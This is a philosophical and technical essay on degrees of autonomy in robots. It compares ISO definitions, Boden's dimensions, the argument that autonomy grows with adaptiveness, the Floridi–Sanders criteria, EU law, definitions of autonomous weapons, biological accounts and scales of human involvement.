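# Degrees of Autonomy in Robots and Other Autonomous Systems: Adaptiveness, Responsibility and Human Agency

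## What it means to call a machine autonomous

Machine autonomy is the capacity of a machine to carry out a task without a person steering it. Engineers use the word for self-driving cars, delivery robots, camera drones that follow their owner and free-flying robots that work in space. They usually treat autonomy as a matter of degree, so one robot can have more of it than another. Safety engineers and ethicists have adopted this usage because much seems to depend on the degree, including how closely a person must watch the machine and who is responsible for the damage when it goes wrong. The word also has an older use in moral philosophy, where it applies to persons, and part of the disagreement about autonomous robots comes from confusing the two uses.

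### Automation and autonomy

A driverless metro train and a mobile robot that carries linen through a hospital both run without a driver, but only the robot works out its route as it goes. The train runs on its own track, which no cars or pedestrians cross. Before the line opened, engineers fixed the train's route and the rules a control system uses to start it, hold it to a set speed and stop it at each platform. If something blocks the track, the train brakes and waits. When a parked bed blocks the hospital corridor, the robot detects the bed, marks that stretch of its map as closed, and computes and takes another route that nobody programmed in advance.

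The metro is an example of automation in the narrow sense, in which a machine carries out a preset function by fixed rules, without learning or choosing how to reach its goal. The hospital robot has operational autonomy, the capacity to sense, decide and act towards a goal without outside control. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It uses "automation" more broadly, for any reduction of human involvement in a task, and treats autonomy as the part of automation that stresses active decision-making.

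Their example of classical automation is a factory welding robot. Precise welding often needs feedback control, in which the controller keeps correcting the motors using fresh measurements, so nobody writes out the exact motor commands beforehand. But feedback alone does not make a machine autonomous. The welding robot still counts as automation because engineers designed the workspace together with the robot, foresaw the variations that would occur and built in a response to each. Designers of autonomous robots can assume much less about the surroundings, and their machines must produce courses of action that nobody specified in advance.

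The hospital robot's code is a set of fixed rules, like the metro's but longer. Its designers fixed a procedure for finding routes, but the routes themselves depend on what the robot meets. The difference between the two machines is one of degree, since a procedure can leave a great deal open or almost nothing. On this account, autonomy also depends on the place as well as the machine. In an empty building with a single corridor, the same robot would do little that the metro does not.

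### Sensing, deciding, acting

The robot makes the detour by following a loop that Gammelli and colleagues call See-Think-Act. It first turns raw signals from cameras, laser scanners and motor sensors into observations of what is nearby. It then combines those observations over time to estimate where it is and what surrounds it, and selects a course that serves its goal. Finally, it converts that course into a path its wheels can physically follow, while low-level controllers keep it on the path despite slips and disturbances. The movement changes what the sensors detect next, and the robot repeats the cycle, revising its plan when the new readings do not fit.

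Few robots perform these functions in a single sequence. In the textbook's example of a four-rotor drone, object detection runs about 30 times a second, the three-dimensional map updates about twice a second, the planner produces trajectories about 10 times a second, and the flight controller runs about 200 times a second. Gammelli and colleagues therefore describe the system as a network of components that pass information to one another. Newer designs replace several components with a single learned model that maps sensor input directly to action, though on their account a robot still has to perform all the functions in some form.

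The network picture matters for degrees of autonomy because a person can take over one component and leave the rest to the machine. For example, a pilot may choose the route while the drone keeps itself level. How autonomous the drone is then depends on which of its functions run without the pilot, and for how long.

### The ISO definition

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the current edition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) terminology standard, defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism "with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles objects or positions them. It defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". ISO therefore classes a remotely operated arm as a "robotic device", not a robot. A note adds that, for a particular application, one can evaluate the degree of autonomy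 by the quality of decision-making and independence from humans. The draft of the next edition (2025), on which ISO voting closed on 1 May 2026, keeps both definitions and the note.

This is a thin notion of autonomy. It requires no learning and no choice of goals, since someone else sets the tasks. Read literally, it even includes the metro, which does its intended job using sensed position and speed, without human intervention. Only the note about decision quality would rank the hospital robot as more autonomous than the metro. ISO also sets no minimum degree of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes typical industrial robots as following completely defined scripts with minimal sensory input and no learning or reasoning. ISO's draft still classes industrial robots as robots, so a scripted arm must have some degree of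 autonomy.

The draft distinguishes operating modes more finely. A robot in automatic mode executes programmed tasks, while a robot in autonomous mode accomplishes an assigned mission without direct human intervention. A semi-autonomous system falls between manual control and full autonomy. It performs some functions, or works some of the time, without human control and relies on people for the rest. ISO covers the case in which the program and the user's inputs jointly determine the robot's motion and either can override the other. For example, the user may steer away from the programmed path, and the program may block a command that would cause a collision. Other semi-autonomous systems alternate between autonomous operation and human control, such as a robot that drives itself until it reaches a door it cannot open and then calls an operator.

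### Operational and personal autonomy

Philosophers have traditionally meant something different by autonomy. The word joins the Greek for "self" and "law", and personal autonomy is a person's capacity to govern their life by reasons and values they accept as their own. Immanuel Kant, who gave the idea its classic form in the eighteenth century, held that a will is autonomous when it obeys a law it gives itself through reason. It lacks autonomy when its rule comes from elsewhere, such as an appetite or another person's command. Someone who keeps a promise because they judge that anyone in their position ought to is following their own law, but someone who keeps it only for fear of being caught is not. The hospital robot falls far short of this standard because, although it selects its corridor, it did not judge the delivery worth making and cannot reject it as pointless.

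In philosophical debate, the strong notion of autonomy is the basis of responsibility and personhood. The technical notion is, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's phrase, "relative and gradual", meaning that a system is autonomous to some degree with respect to human control. Responsibility requires autonomy, but a system can be technically autonomous without any question of its own responsibility arising. In *Roboethics* (2012), the roboticist Veruggio and the philosopher Keith Abney describe what a robot would need to be autonomous in the strong sense. It would have to choose its actions freely and self-consciously and hold a morality it had chosen for itself. The robot, rather than its designers and builders, would then be responsible for its actions.

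Some philosophers object that engineers blur even the difference between autonomy and automatism. As Spiegel (2024) explains in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, they hold that an autonomous being prescribes the laws that govern its actions, whereas an automaton makes movements that someone else programmed. Spiegel regards the boundary as fluid, because learning algorithms function quite independently of their programmers and users, which makes them more autonomous than a coffee machine. This is a good point about the boundary between automation and operational autonomy, but it does not extend to personal autonomy, because a system that does something its programmers did not foresee has not thereby adopted any law as its own. Spiegel finds no evidence of an AI that is autonomous in the sense of being responsible.

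Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020) make the fullest case for separating human from technical autonomy in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*. They argue that people developed the vocabulary of autonomy and responsibility for human agents living in societies, where "autonomy" is a normative term that concerns how people ought to act and treat one another. When applied to a robot, the term is descriptive and means that the machine interacts with its environment without remote control. Confusing the two uses humanises the machine and then risks drawing conclusions about what ought to be from facts alone, an error that philosophers associate with David Hume and G. E. Moore.

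A doctor has a reason to respect a patient's refusal of treatment because the patient is autonomous. A linen robot in the same hospital is autonomous only in the sense that it runs without an operator, which gives nobody a reason to let it keep running. Confusing these two senses also distorts questions of blame. Funk and Coeckelbergh list the robot, the user, the engineer and the seller as candidates for responsibility when a robot causes damage. The robot seems to belong on that list largely because people have already described it in words made for persons.

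For the descriptive use they propose a ladder of six forms of tool, sorted by how far the human body supplies the energy, the movement and the framework of aims and monitoring:

- With *handcraft* tools such as a hand axe, the user supplies everything.
- *Machines* and *automats*, from excavators to weaving machines, bring their own energy and some of the routine, while people still solve the problems and set the aims.
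- *Embedded technical autonomy* means that the tool emulates some problem-solving within aims that people have set, as when a social robot answers an unexpected sentence.
- *Technical semi-autonomy* means that the tool also finds some aims of its own under human monitoring. Their example is a social robot that registers how often its user forgets the door key and starts memory games. (ISO uses "semi-autonomous" differently, for control shared with a user.)
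- *Autonomy* without qualification would be total, and they place it in science fiction.

The ladder fits poorly with the argument that precedes it. If technical and human autonomy differ in kind, a ladder of tools should not end in something that its inventors no longer want to call a tool. Funk and Coeckelbergh also hold that a tool becomes more "autonomous" as it takes over more features of human bodily action, which measures the tool against humans even though the term is meant to be purely descriptive. Their warning still holds despite this problem. Veruggio and Operto (2006) had reached a similar view from the engineering side in *Roboethics*, where they wrote that a concept such as autonomy does not have the same meaning in humans, animals and machines.

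### What "graded" can mean

To say that operational autonomy comes in degrees can mean three different things, and they license different conclusions.

A ranking shows only whether each system is above, below or level with another. The six forms of tool are a ranking, as are most published scales of autonomy. We can conclude that a social robot ranks above an excavator, but not by how much, and the average of two ranks has no clear meaning.

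If autonomy were a measurable quantity like mass, it would have a unit, and it would make sense to say that one robot had twice as much as another, or that two successive software updates had added equal amounts. Hours of operation without human help can be measured this way, but they are only one of the things people mean by autonomy.

A profile gives each system a separate score for each dimension of autonomy. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden treats autonomy as having several dimensions, and ISO's note, with its two criteria, supports this view. One robot is clearly more autonomous than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Otherwise, we can't say which has more autonomy until someone decides how much each dimension counts.

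A single figure for a robot's degree of autonomy can hide a choice about which criteria matter most. Suppose a lawn robot wanders at random but needs no attention for weeks, and scores 0.9 for independence and 0.2 for decision quality. A hospital robot plans well in crowded corridors but often calls for help, and scores 0.5 for independence and 0.8 for decision quality. If both criteria count equally, the hospital robot leads by 0.65 to 0.55. If independence carries four-fifths of the weight, the lawn robot leads by 0.76 to 0.56. The order flips when the weight on independence passes 0.6, even though neither robot has changed. Because ISO ties the assessment to a particular application, the same machine may also have different profiles in different jobs.

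### Two movements and a claim

Robot ethics got its name shortly before much of this analysis was written. The Scuola di Robotica, an Italian robotics school, held the First International Symposium on Roboethics in Sanremo on 30 and 31 January 2004, according to the school's closing report, *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004). In 2005 the European Robotics Research Network funded a project to design a roadmap for the new field, and Veruggio and Operto describe its target as the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. Responsible robotics developed in the 2010s from "responsible research and innovation", a slogan of European research policy. Under this approach, those who develop, deploy and use robots must act responsibly throughout a robot's life, and responsibility stays with people.

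Both movements had to deal with machines whose behaviour changes in use. Veruggio (2010) pointed out in *Roboethics* that people have a limited ability to explain, predict and control personal robots that learn. Funk and Coeckelbergh quote a working definition, put before the European Parliament in 2016, that lists adapting to the environment as one characteristic of a "smart autonomous robot" and self-learning as an optional one. In these texts, adaptiveness may mean reacting to a blocked corridor, learning a user's habits or even changing the machine's goals. Many roboticists and ethicists nevertheless make the same general claim about all these kinds of adaptiveness, that the more adaptive a machine's behaviour is, the more autonomous the machine is.

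## The argument that autonomy grows with adaptiveness

The usual argument that autonomy grows with adaptiveness goes back to work in the early 1990s on robots and on artificial life, the study of living processes through computer models. In *Autonomy and Artificiality*, Boden (1993) started from two seemingly contradictory intuitions about what takes autonomy away from an agent. She reconciled them in an account of machine autonomy that later writers have built on.

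### Two intuitions about control

According to one intuition, an agent loses autonomy when its surroundings determine what it does. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, explained an ant's erratic path to its nest as a series of simple, immediate reactions to obstacles. The path looks complicated because the ground is complicated, and the ant contributes little. Most of Simon's colleagues tried to build machines that contributed more to their own behavior. Their robots used an internal model to plan their actions, then carried out the plan in simplified rooms with flat floors and plain shapes. An unforeseen detail could make such a robot stop or repeat a useless movement.

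The opposing intuition is that following a plan takes away a robot's autonomy. Researchers in situated robotics did without detailed plans and regarded a robot that follows a preset plan as a puppet. They designed a robot's body and reflexes so that it would respond suitably to any obstacle it met, and they described the resulting artificial insects as autonomous agents.

An artificial insect of this kind is well adapted because its build suits its surroundings, but it need not adapt, or change with experience. Boden noted that engineers still made most of these robots by hand. The puppet objection therefore applies to them too, since the designer's foresight is still built in, only in the sensors and legs instead of the software.

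### Boden's three dimensions

Boden reconciled the intuitions by denying that autonomy is all or nothing. She graded the control of behaviour on three dimensions, which she described without naming. Short labels make them easier to follow:

- *Indirectness.* Control is direct when the present state of the surroundings alone determines the response. It is indirect when inner mechanisms that depend on the agent's own history come in between. Two robots of the same model with different pasts may then respond differently to the same blocked door.
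- *Self-generation.* An agent's controlling mechanisms may arise from its own activity, or someone else may impose them. Boden's illustration is a simulated flock from 1987. Each simulated bird keeps a minimum distance from other objects, matches its neighbours' velocity and moves towards the centre of the group around it. The flock parts at an obstacle and re-forms behind it, although no rule mentions a flock.
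- *Revisability.* An agent may be able to reflect on its own mechanisms and change them selectively, in the light of its general interests or the problem at hand. A person does this on noticing that a habit no longer serves them and dropping it.

She concluded that an individual has more autonomy the more its behaviour comes from mechanisms that are self-generated, respond closely to the situation, and can be modified by wider concerns. Both intuitions fit this view. Simon's ant has little autonomy because its control is direct, and the planning robot has little because somebody else wrote its plan.

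Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, treats the dimensions as the axes of an "autonomy space", in which an entity becomes more autonomous as its values rise. This can leave two systems unranked when each scores higher on a different dimension, as Boden's examples show. She thought that artificial life showed how unplanned order arises but was no help in understanding conscious deliberation. She thought the best models of deliberation were the older planning programs, which did badly on self-generation. Her account does not settle which kind of system had more autonomy overall.

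Wheeler adds that self-organisation cannot be enough for autonomy, because slime moulds and some chemical reactions also self-organise. Wheeler also objects that Boden's dimensions leave out an agent's ability to form its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience, which full autonomy requires. That ability is part of personal autonomy, so a robot could score well on all three dimensions and still lack autonomy in the moral philosopher's sense.

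### The argument in steps

Russell and Norvig take a similar view in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), where they count a system as autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. From the second edition (2003), they express the same idea by saying that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own percepts, the inputs from its sensors. They do not conclude that engineers should maximise autonomy in every machine. One of the chief design principles in the 1995 edition is that agents should know things, and a robot with no built-in knowledge would have to start by guessing.

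With Boden's dimensions, this criterion yields the following argument:

1. An agent is autonomous to the extent that its behaviour comes from mechanisms of its own, and not from its present surroundings or another agent's plan.
2. If a machine cannot learn, its designer has fixed every rule that links what it senses to what it does.
3. If a machine can learn, its experience changes some of those rules.
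4. A rule that experience has shaped belongs to the machine more than a rule that its designer wrote.
5. So a machine gains autonomy as learning shapes more of its rules.
6. A machine is more adaptive the more learning shapes its rules.
7. Therefore, other things being equal, the more adaptive a machine is, the more autonomous it is.

Adaptiveness here means learning. The argument would not work if it meant reacting, because a machine that merely reacts more readily is closer to Simon's ant. Still, a direct reaction does not always reduce autonomy. Wheeler, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, points out that a sensible agent in sudden danger would want to dodge by reflex. The argument would be stronger if adaptiveness meant changing goals, because experience would then shape what the machine pursues as well as how. But few robots change their goals, and they do so only in the limited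 sense described below.

The hospital robot that replans its route around a parked bed falls between reacting and learning. It records what it has encountered on its map, so its control is partly indirect, but its route-finding rules stay as the engineers wrote them.

The argument's main weakness is that it concerns independence from the designer, whereas roboticists usually call a machine autonomous when it can work without an operator stepping in. A machine can meet that standard even if its designer wrote every rule it follows. Learning may make a machine less dependent on its designer without making it less dependent on an operator, and most of the objections below rest on that difference.

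### The learning ladder

Recent authors have turned the argument into a ladder, with each rung leaving more for the machine to settle. Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, begin by reversing the features of automatic systems. An automatic system has a fixed set of precise tasks, cannot learn and behaves predictably, so an autonomous one should learn, pursue fairly general goals and be harder to predict. van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, give a similar ladder. Between them, the two papers distinguish these rungs:

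- *Learning how to do a set task.* The standard method is reinforcement learning. People specify a reward, a number that the robot receives for doing well. By trial and error, the robot finds a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. People fix the reward and the robot finds the policy.
- *Choosing intermediate tasks.* For van Lier and colleagues, the robot generates sub-goals of its own and builds skills that it later combines to do the assigned task. A robot told to clear a table might practise opening the dishwasher first. Pianca and Santucci describe a more limited version, in which the robot chooses what to work on from a list that people have drawn up.
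- *Finding goals through open-ended learning.* The robot has no single task to solve. It finds new goals and skills for itself, using signals such as novelty, surprise or improvement in its own competence.

An example with invented figures shows how a machine can "find a goal" on the last rung. Suppose a robot arm has a drawer, a light switch and a ball within reach, and its programmer has written a rule that it should practise the activity whose success rate has risen most over its latest trials. The rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent for opening the drawer and from 95 to 96 per cent for pressing the switch, and stayed at zero for catching the ball. Opening the drawer has the largest gain, so the arm keeps practising it, although nobody specified that goal. When its success there levels off, another activity will offer a larger gain and the arm will switch to it.

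Designers therefore remain involved at every level. Pianca and Santucci describe the robot's ultimate goal in such research as very general, such as being curious. For van Lier and colleagues, it is the meta-task of learning as much as possible. They argue that a sufficiently general heuristic, unlike a prescriptive rule that fixes what a system will do, leaves open which goals the system will set itself and which skills it will acquire. Both papers reserve full autonomy for an agent that sets its own final goals, and Pianca and Santucci treat that as hypothetical for machines.

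The ladder is best understood as ranking robots by how much their designers left unspecified. It gives no reason to think that the rungs are evenly spaced, or that a robot on a higher rung needs less help. The top rung is also not always the best one for a robot. Van Lier and colleagues acknowledge that such a high level of autonomy is far removed from most applied robotics, where people build a machine for a particular purpose. They expect the techniques to help mainly when people cannot fully describe the task or the surroundings beforehand.

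Some engineers go further and make learning a condition of any autonomy. Ezenkwu and Starkey (2020), in *Technical Opinion*, list learning alongside perception, actuation, context-awareness and decision-making as the minimum that separates an autonomous system from an automated one. They count self-motivation and identifying one's own goals among the more advanced attributes. By this standard, the hospital robot would count as automated unless it learned, however well it coped with a blocked corridor. ISO's less demanding definition does not require learning.

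Their animal examples do not support such a strict condition. They describe how moths, under attack from bats over tens of millions of years, evolved ears and sounds that jam a bat's echolocation, and they call this a product of autonomy. But natural selection changed the moths over many generations. A single moth that inherits its jamming call has not learned it, just as a robot has not learned a skill that its designer installed. Another example, trichoplax, is a tiny marine animal with coordinated feeding behaviour but no nervous system. If trichoplax is highly autonomous, as they suggest, a high degree of autonomy must be possible with little or no learning.

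### Machines that run unaided without learning

The most obvious objection is that a machine with fixed rules can work for years without help. *Agents Situated in Environments*, part of an AI textbook, defines an autonomous agent as one that acts in the world without human intervention. Under this definition, which does not mention learning, such a machine is highly autonomous.

Pianca and Santucci reply that an automatic system needs little supervision only because it executes a fixed sequence in a limited context. They say an autonomous system can cope with more contexts because it can select tasks and actions using what it has learned. This reply answers the example of the driverless metro, which runs on a closed track. A landmine is a more extreme case, since it can lie unattended for decades and still explode when someone steps on it. Few people would call it autonomous for that reason,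 so autonomy must mean more than operating without help.

The reply works less well against a robot whose fixed rules cope with a wide range of situations. A good route planner can get a robot around obstacles its programmers never saw, in a building they never visited, without changing its own code. In *Autonomy*, a review of artificial life research, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) found that the common engineering usage does not exclude machines whose behaviour people have completely specified in advance. They also quote two roboticists who object that such an agent is hardly autonomous, because the experimenter largely dictates its behaviour. The two sides disagree about whether the designer counts as an outside controller. Users of the engineering definition need not think so, but Russell and Norvig hold that the designer's contribution counts against autonomy.

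The reply's remaining claim is that a machine that can change its rules should have an advantage in conditions its designers did not anticipate, since they cannot foresee everything. But this makes adaptiveness a means to autonomy, and it helps only when conditions change and the machine learns the right thing.

### Machines that learn with constant help

A learning robot may need more help than one with fixed behaviour, because it learns by trial and error and someone has to deal with its mistakes. Ezenkwu and Starkey note that the most widely applied kind of reinforcement learning needs a lot of experience and adapts slowly when its goals or surroundings change. Pianca and Santucci accept that an autonomous robot is quite unpredictable before it has learned how to act properly.

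The best reply is that early help can make a robot more independent later. A robot that calls an operator 20 times in its first week and twice in its tenth has become more autonomous in the engineer's sense, and learning may well be the reason. Pianca and Santucci go further, arguing that robots that work among people acquire their autonomy through interaction with others and could not have it from the start.

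This reply holds only if the number of interventions falls and stays down when the work changes. Even if it falls, the cause may be something other than the robot's learning. For example, staff may have stopped leaving beds in the corridor. The seven-step argument does not help here, because it is about where the robot's rules come from, not whether they work.

### Adaptation under a trainer's control

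Another difficulty is that a system can adapt a great deal while people still decide what it adapts towards. In supervised learning, people label each training example with the correct answer, and the system adjusts itself until its outputs match. Ezenkwu and Starkey object to supervised learning as a route to autonomy because a robot in an unknown place has no teacher to supply the labels. Reinforcement learning does not need labels but still depends on a reward that people design. Pianca and Santucci concede that, in these methods, the machine can work out the "how" independently but the "what" always comes from outside.

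An image program that Boden describes shows that a system can be adaptive without directing itself. The artist and programmer Karl Sims wrote it in 1991. It starts from a random image, makes 19 changes to the rule that produced it, and displays the original with the 19 new images. A person picks one image for further mutation, or two for the program to combine, and the cycle repeats. The program rewrites its own rules in every generation, and Sims often could not explain why a particular image appeared, but a person chooses the parents of every generation by taste.

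Boden can answer that self-generation already covers such cases. Mechanisms selected by a trainer are less self-generated than those arising from the agent's own activity, so a trained system scores lower. I think robots on the open-ended rung also partly escape the objection, since no trainer chooses their particular goals.

That answer preserves Boden's account but weakens the simple claim that autonomy grows with adaptiveness. Suppose two robots run the same learning software and change their behaviour equally over a month. One copies demonstrations by the staff, while the other learns from its own trials. They are equally adaptive, but only the second has come to depend less on other people's choices. The weak point in the argument is treating any rule shaped by experience as the machine's own, because a trainer can arrange the experience and so write the rule indirectly.

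### Autonomy and adaptiveness as separate criteria

Several definitions avoid the problem by separating autonomy from adaptiveness. In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders gave an artificial agent three characteristics, whose definitions are quoted in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022). *Interactivity* means the agent and its environment can act on each other. *Autonomy* means the agent can change its internal state without the change being a direct response to interaction. *Adaptability* means interactions can change the rules by which the agent changes state.

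A formula makes the difference easier to see. Let *s* be the agent's present state, *x* the input it receives and *f* the rule that determines its next state, so that

next state = *f*(*s*, *x*).

The agent is autonomous in this sense if *s* can change even when no new *x* arrives. It is adaptable if experience can change *f*. A robot that keeps refining its route between sensor readings by a fixed procedure is autonomous but not adaptable. A spam filter that does nothing between messages, and changes its rules only when a user marks a message as junk, is adaptable but not autonomous. These definitions therefore do not imply that more of one property means more of the other.

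Relying on this separation has two problems. First, the criterion for autonomy is weak on its own, because even a kitchen timer changes state with no further input. Second, the line between state and rule depends on how we describe the system. Floridi and Sanders define their criteria relative to a "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to track. Taddeo and Blanchard give the weights of a neural network as an example of what makes up an internal state. Learning adjusts those weights, so on that description it changes the network's state, and adaptability becomes a form of autonomy. If we track only the network's behaviour, the same adjustment looks like a change of rule. Defenders of the claim that autonomy grows with adaptiveness could use this to argue that the two properties are closer than the definitions suggest, but they would have to defend their choice of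 description.

European law also separates autonomy from adaptiveness. The EU's AI Act (2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and that "may" exhibit adaptiveness after deployment. The European Commission's guidelines on that definition (2025) treat the two properties as distinct but closely related, and take "may" to mean that adaptiveness is optional. In the Act, adaptiveness means self-learning that changes a system's behaviour during use. A robot whose software learns only before deployment can therefore still count as an AI system with some level of autonomy. Not every fixed program qualifies, because the Act also requires that the system infer how to generate its outputs.

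Taddeo and Blanchard similarly separate autonomy from adaptiveness in weapons. They compared 12 definitions of autonomous weapons from states and international organisations, and found that only the French and Chinese ones emphasised the ability to adapt. They think the others are wrong to leave it out, because learning makes a weapon harder to predict. But their own definition does not require learning. An autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its internal states in pursuit of a goal without another agent's direct intervention, and it "may" also be able to change its own transition rules, so a weapon with fixed rules can still be autonomous. They place autonomy, adapting capabilities and human control on separate continua.

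The choice of definition affects regulation. In 2016, France defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that would probably be able to learn, and said that none yet existed. Taddeo and Blanchard argue that definitions focused on future systems distract from the problems of existing weapons. A state that treated learning as part of autonomy could oppose "autonomous weapons" while fielding weapons that select and attack targets by fixed rules.

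Taddeo and Blanchard have trouble drawing the lower boundary of autonomy. They exclude landmines, which only react to a trigger and pursue no goal. But their example of an autonomous weapon that does not adapt is a sensor that detects an incoming object and an algorithm that fires at it, which seems little different from a landmine with better sensors. Their distinction between autonomy and adaptiveness does not depend on this example, since a weapon that searches an area and tracks a target by fixed rules would illustrate it better.

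### Two invented robots

A hypothetical comparison combines these senses of autonomy. Robots A and B deliver linen in the same hospital. Robot A never learns and needs no interventions in 100 hours of work. Robot B updates its rules every day based on what it has encountered, and needs 20 interventions in the same amount of time. People set the tasks for both.

| Sense of autonomy | More autonomous | Reason |
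|---|---|---|
| Working without human intervention | A | No interventions against 20 |
| Behaviour shaped by its own experience (Russell and Norvig) | B | Only B's rules change with what it meets |
| Self-generated mechanisms (Boden) | B, if it learns from its own trials | If B mostly copies staff corrections, its lead shrinks |
| Changing state without new input (Floridi and Sanders) | Neither | Both can continue planning between sensor readings |
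| Setting final goals | Neither | People set the tasks for both |

A hospital manager deciding how many operators to employ should care about the number of interventions, and by that measure A is clearly better. A researcher interested in how far a machine has moved beyond its original programming has good reason to rank B higher. We learn nothing more by asking which robot is "really" more autonomous.

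The ranking by interventions can change when the robots' work changes. Suppose the hospital moves both robots to an unfamiliar building for 200 hours. Robot A needs 40 interventions in the first 100 hours and another 40 in the second, because it repeats its mistakes. Robot B needs 30 and then 15. Over all 300 hours, including the time in the old building, A has needed 80 interventions and B 65. Learning has made B more autonomous in the operator's sense as well. If both robots had stayed in the old building and performed as before, A would still have needed fewer interventions.

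### Strict proportion and "the more, the more"

People sometimes express the link by saying that autonomy is proportional to adaptiveness. Taken literally, that is a much stronger claim than Boden's. If autonomy were strictly proportional to adaptiveness, then

autonomy = *k* × adaptiveness

for some constant *k*. Doubling a robot's adaptiveness would double its autonomy. Both properties would need units and a true zero, which a ladder of rungs does not provide. A robot with no adaptiveness would also have no autonomy whatever. If adaptiveness means learning, robot A would score zero after working for 100 hours without anyone's help. That result alone rules out strict proportion for operational autonomy.

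Boden concludes that if two agents are otherwise alike, the one with more self-generated, responsive and modifiable mechanisms has more autonomy. This orders the agents without specifying how much more autonomy one has than the other. Boden does not treat adaptiveness as the only factor, since a machine can change a great deal without being the source of its own changes.

Even "the more, the more" depends heavily on "other things being equal", and they rarely stay equal when engineers add learning to a robot. Learning may also change the robot's reliability, how much supervision it needs and the range of places where it can work. Robots A and B differ in all the ways that matter to their operators, so the principle can't be used to determine which of them an operator would find more autonomous.

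A looser claim is that more adaptive robots tend to need less human help. This may well be true in unfamiliar surroundings, but it is an empirical claim. Boden's conceptual argument cannot establish it, and neither can the learning ladder, which sorts machines by what people have left open. To test it, researchers would have to compare learning and non-learning robots at the same work and count how often each needed help, including after conditions changed.

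### The biological view

Autonomy also depends on adaptation in another tradition, which starts from living things. Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, an unfinished draft, argues that a system must produce and sustain itself before it can govern itself. An organism takes in matter and energy and uses them to build and repair the body that takes them in. Metabolism builds and repairs the body, while activities such as breathing and moving about bring in the matter and energy. Barandiaran calls this *basic autonomy*.

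In animals, behaviour becomes partly independent of this chemistry. Metabolic reactions are too slow to control fast movement in a large body, so a nervous system controls it instead. But the nervous system must still keep what Barandiaran calls essential variables, such as glucose level, within limits the animal can survive. An animal has behavioural autonomy when it does this by regulating its own interactions with its surroundings, rather than through outside help such as a parent's care.

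Barandiaran links autonomy to adaptiveness more directly than Boden does, claiming that the greater an agent's capacity for "adaptively guided" restructuring of itself, the greater its behavioural autonomy. Restructuring is adaptively guided only when signals from the animal's essential variables guide the changes, so that the animal's own survival determines what counts as an improvement. The drawer-opening arm also changes its behaviour, but failing to open drawers would not endanger it, and its standard of success comes from a programmer.

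A robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs low comes closer, because it keeps a variable it depends on within limits. But it does not make its battery or any other part of its body. Froese and colleagues distinguish *behavioural autonomy*, a capacity for stable or flexible interaction with the environment, from *constitutive autonomy*, in which a system produces and maintains its own identity. They point out that if autonomy requires self-constitution, no robot in 2007 was autonomous. The same is true of today's delivery robots and drones, which people assemble from parts and repair when they break.

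Constitutive autonomy is also hard to grade. Froese and colleagues cite the biologist Francisco Varela, who held that a system either produces itself in this way or does not. They also mention researchers who allow degrees, for example by asking how actively a system contributes to its own persistence, and they leave the question open. If Varela is right, adaptiveness cannot gradually increase a robot's constitutive autonomy.

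Engineers can fairly object that this view sets a standard almost no artificial system meets, so it cannot help them compare two robots, which is what they want degrees of autonomy for. Froese and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they also criticise the behavioural approach for setting requirements that many machines meet trivially. They propose keeping both dimensions. They judged that by 2007 artificial agents had become more autonomous in their behaviour than those of the early 1990s, but that most research had not addressed how a machine could constitute itself. On this account, learning can increase only a robot's behavioural autonomy. For example, a robot arm that has taught itself many ways to grip a cup still needs a technician when one of its motors burns out.

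## How degrees of autonomy are measured

Most published scales grade a machine's autonomy by how little it needs people while it works. Few take account of where the machine's rules came from, so a robot that learned a job usually gets the same rating as one programmed to do it. Researchers in artificial life and neuroscience have proposed measures that instead estimate how much a system's own past determines what it does next. A device as simple as a clock scores high on some of these measures.

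### Scales of human involvement

The best-known scale comes from a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on vehicles that people steer or supervise remotely. Its ten levels describe how a person and a computer divide a decision. In the version engineers usually cite, the person does everything at level 1. Over the next three levels, the computer lists the options, narrows them down and recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking. Levels 7 to 9 differ in how much it tells the person afterwards, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

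In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, as Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024) recount in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*. Each function is rated separately on a scale from manual to fully automatic, which shows what part of the job the computer has taken over, as a single number does not. A collision-warning system in a car, for example, rates high on acquiring and analysing information but leaves the braking to the driver.

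ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), a framework from a working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rates autonomy on three axes: mission complexity, environmental difficulty and the extent of human interaction. Because metrics on all three axes contribute to the rating, a vehicle that crosses rubble unaided rates higher than one that crosses an empty car park unaided. Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, object that ALFUS does not characterise tasks or environments, and that its metrics lack the quantitative meaning needed for mathematical analysis.

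Beer, Fisk and Rogers designed their ten-level scale for robots that work with people. It assigns a level according to who senses, who plans and who acts. At the level called batch processing, for example, the person and the robot both monitor the surroundings, the person sets the goal and the plan, and the robot carries out the plan. At higher levels, the robot performs more of these functions. Their definition of autonomy covers goals that people give the robot as well as goals it creates, so a robot can reach the top level without creating its own goals.

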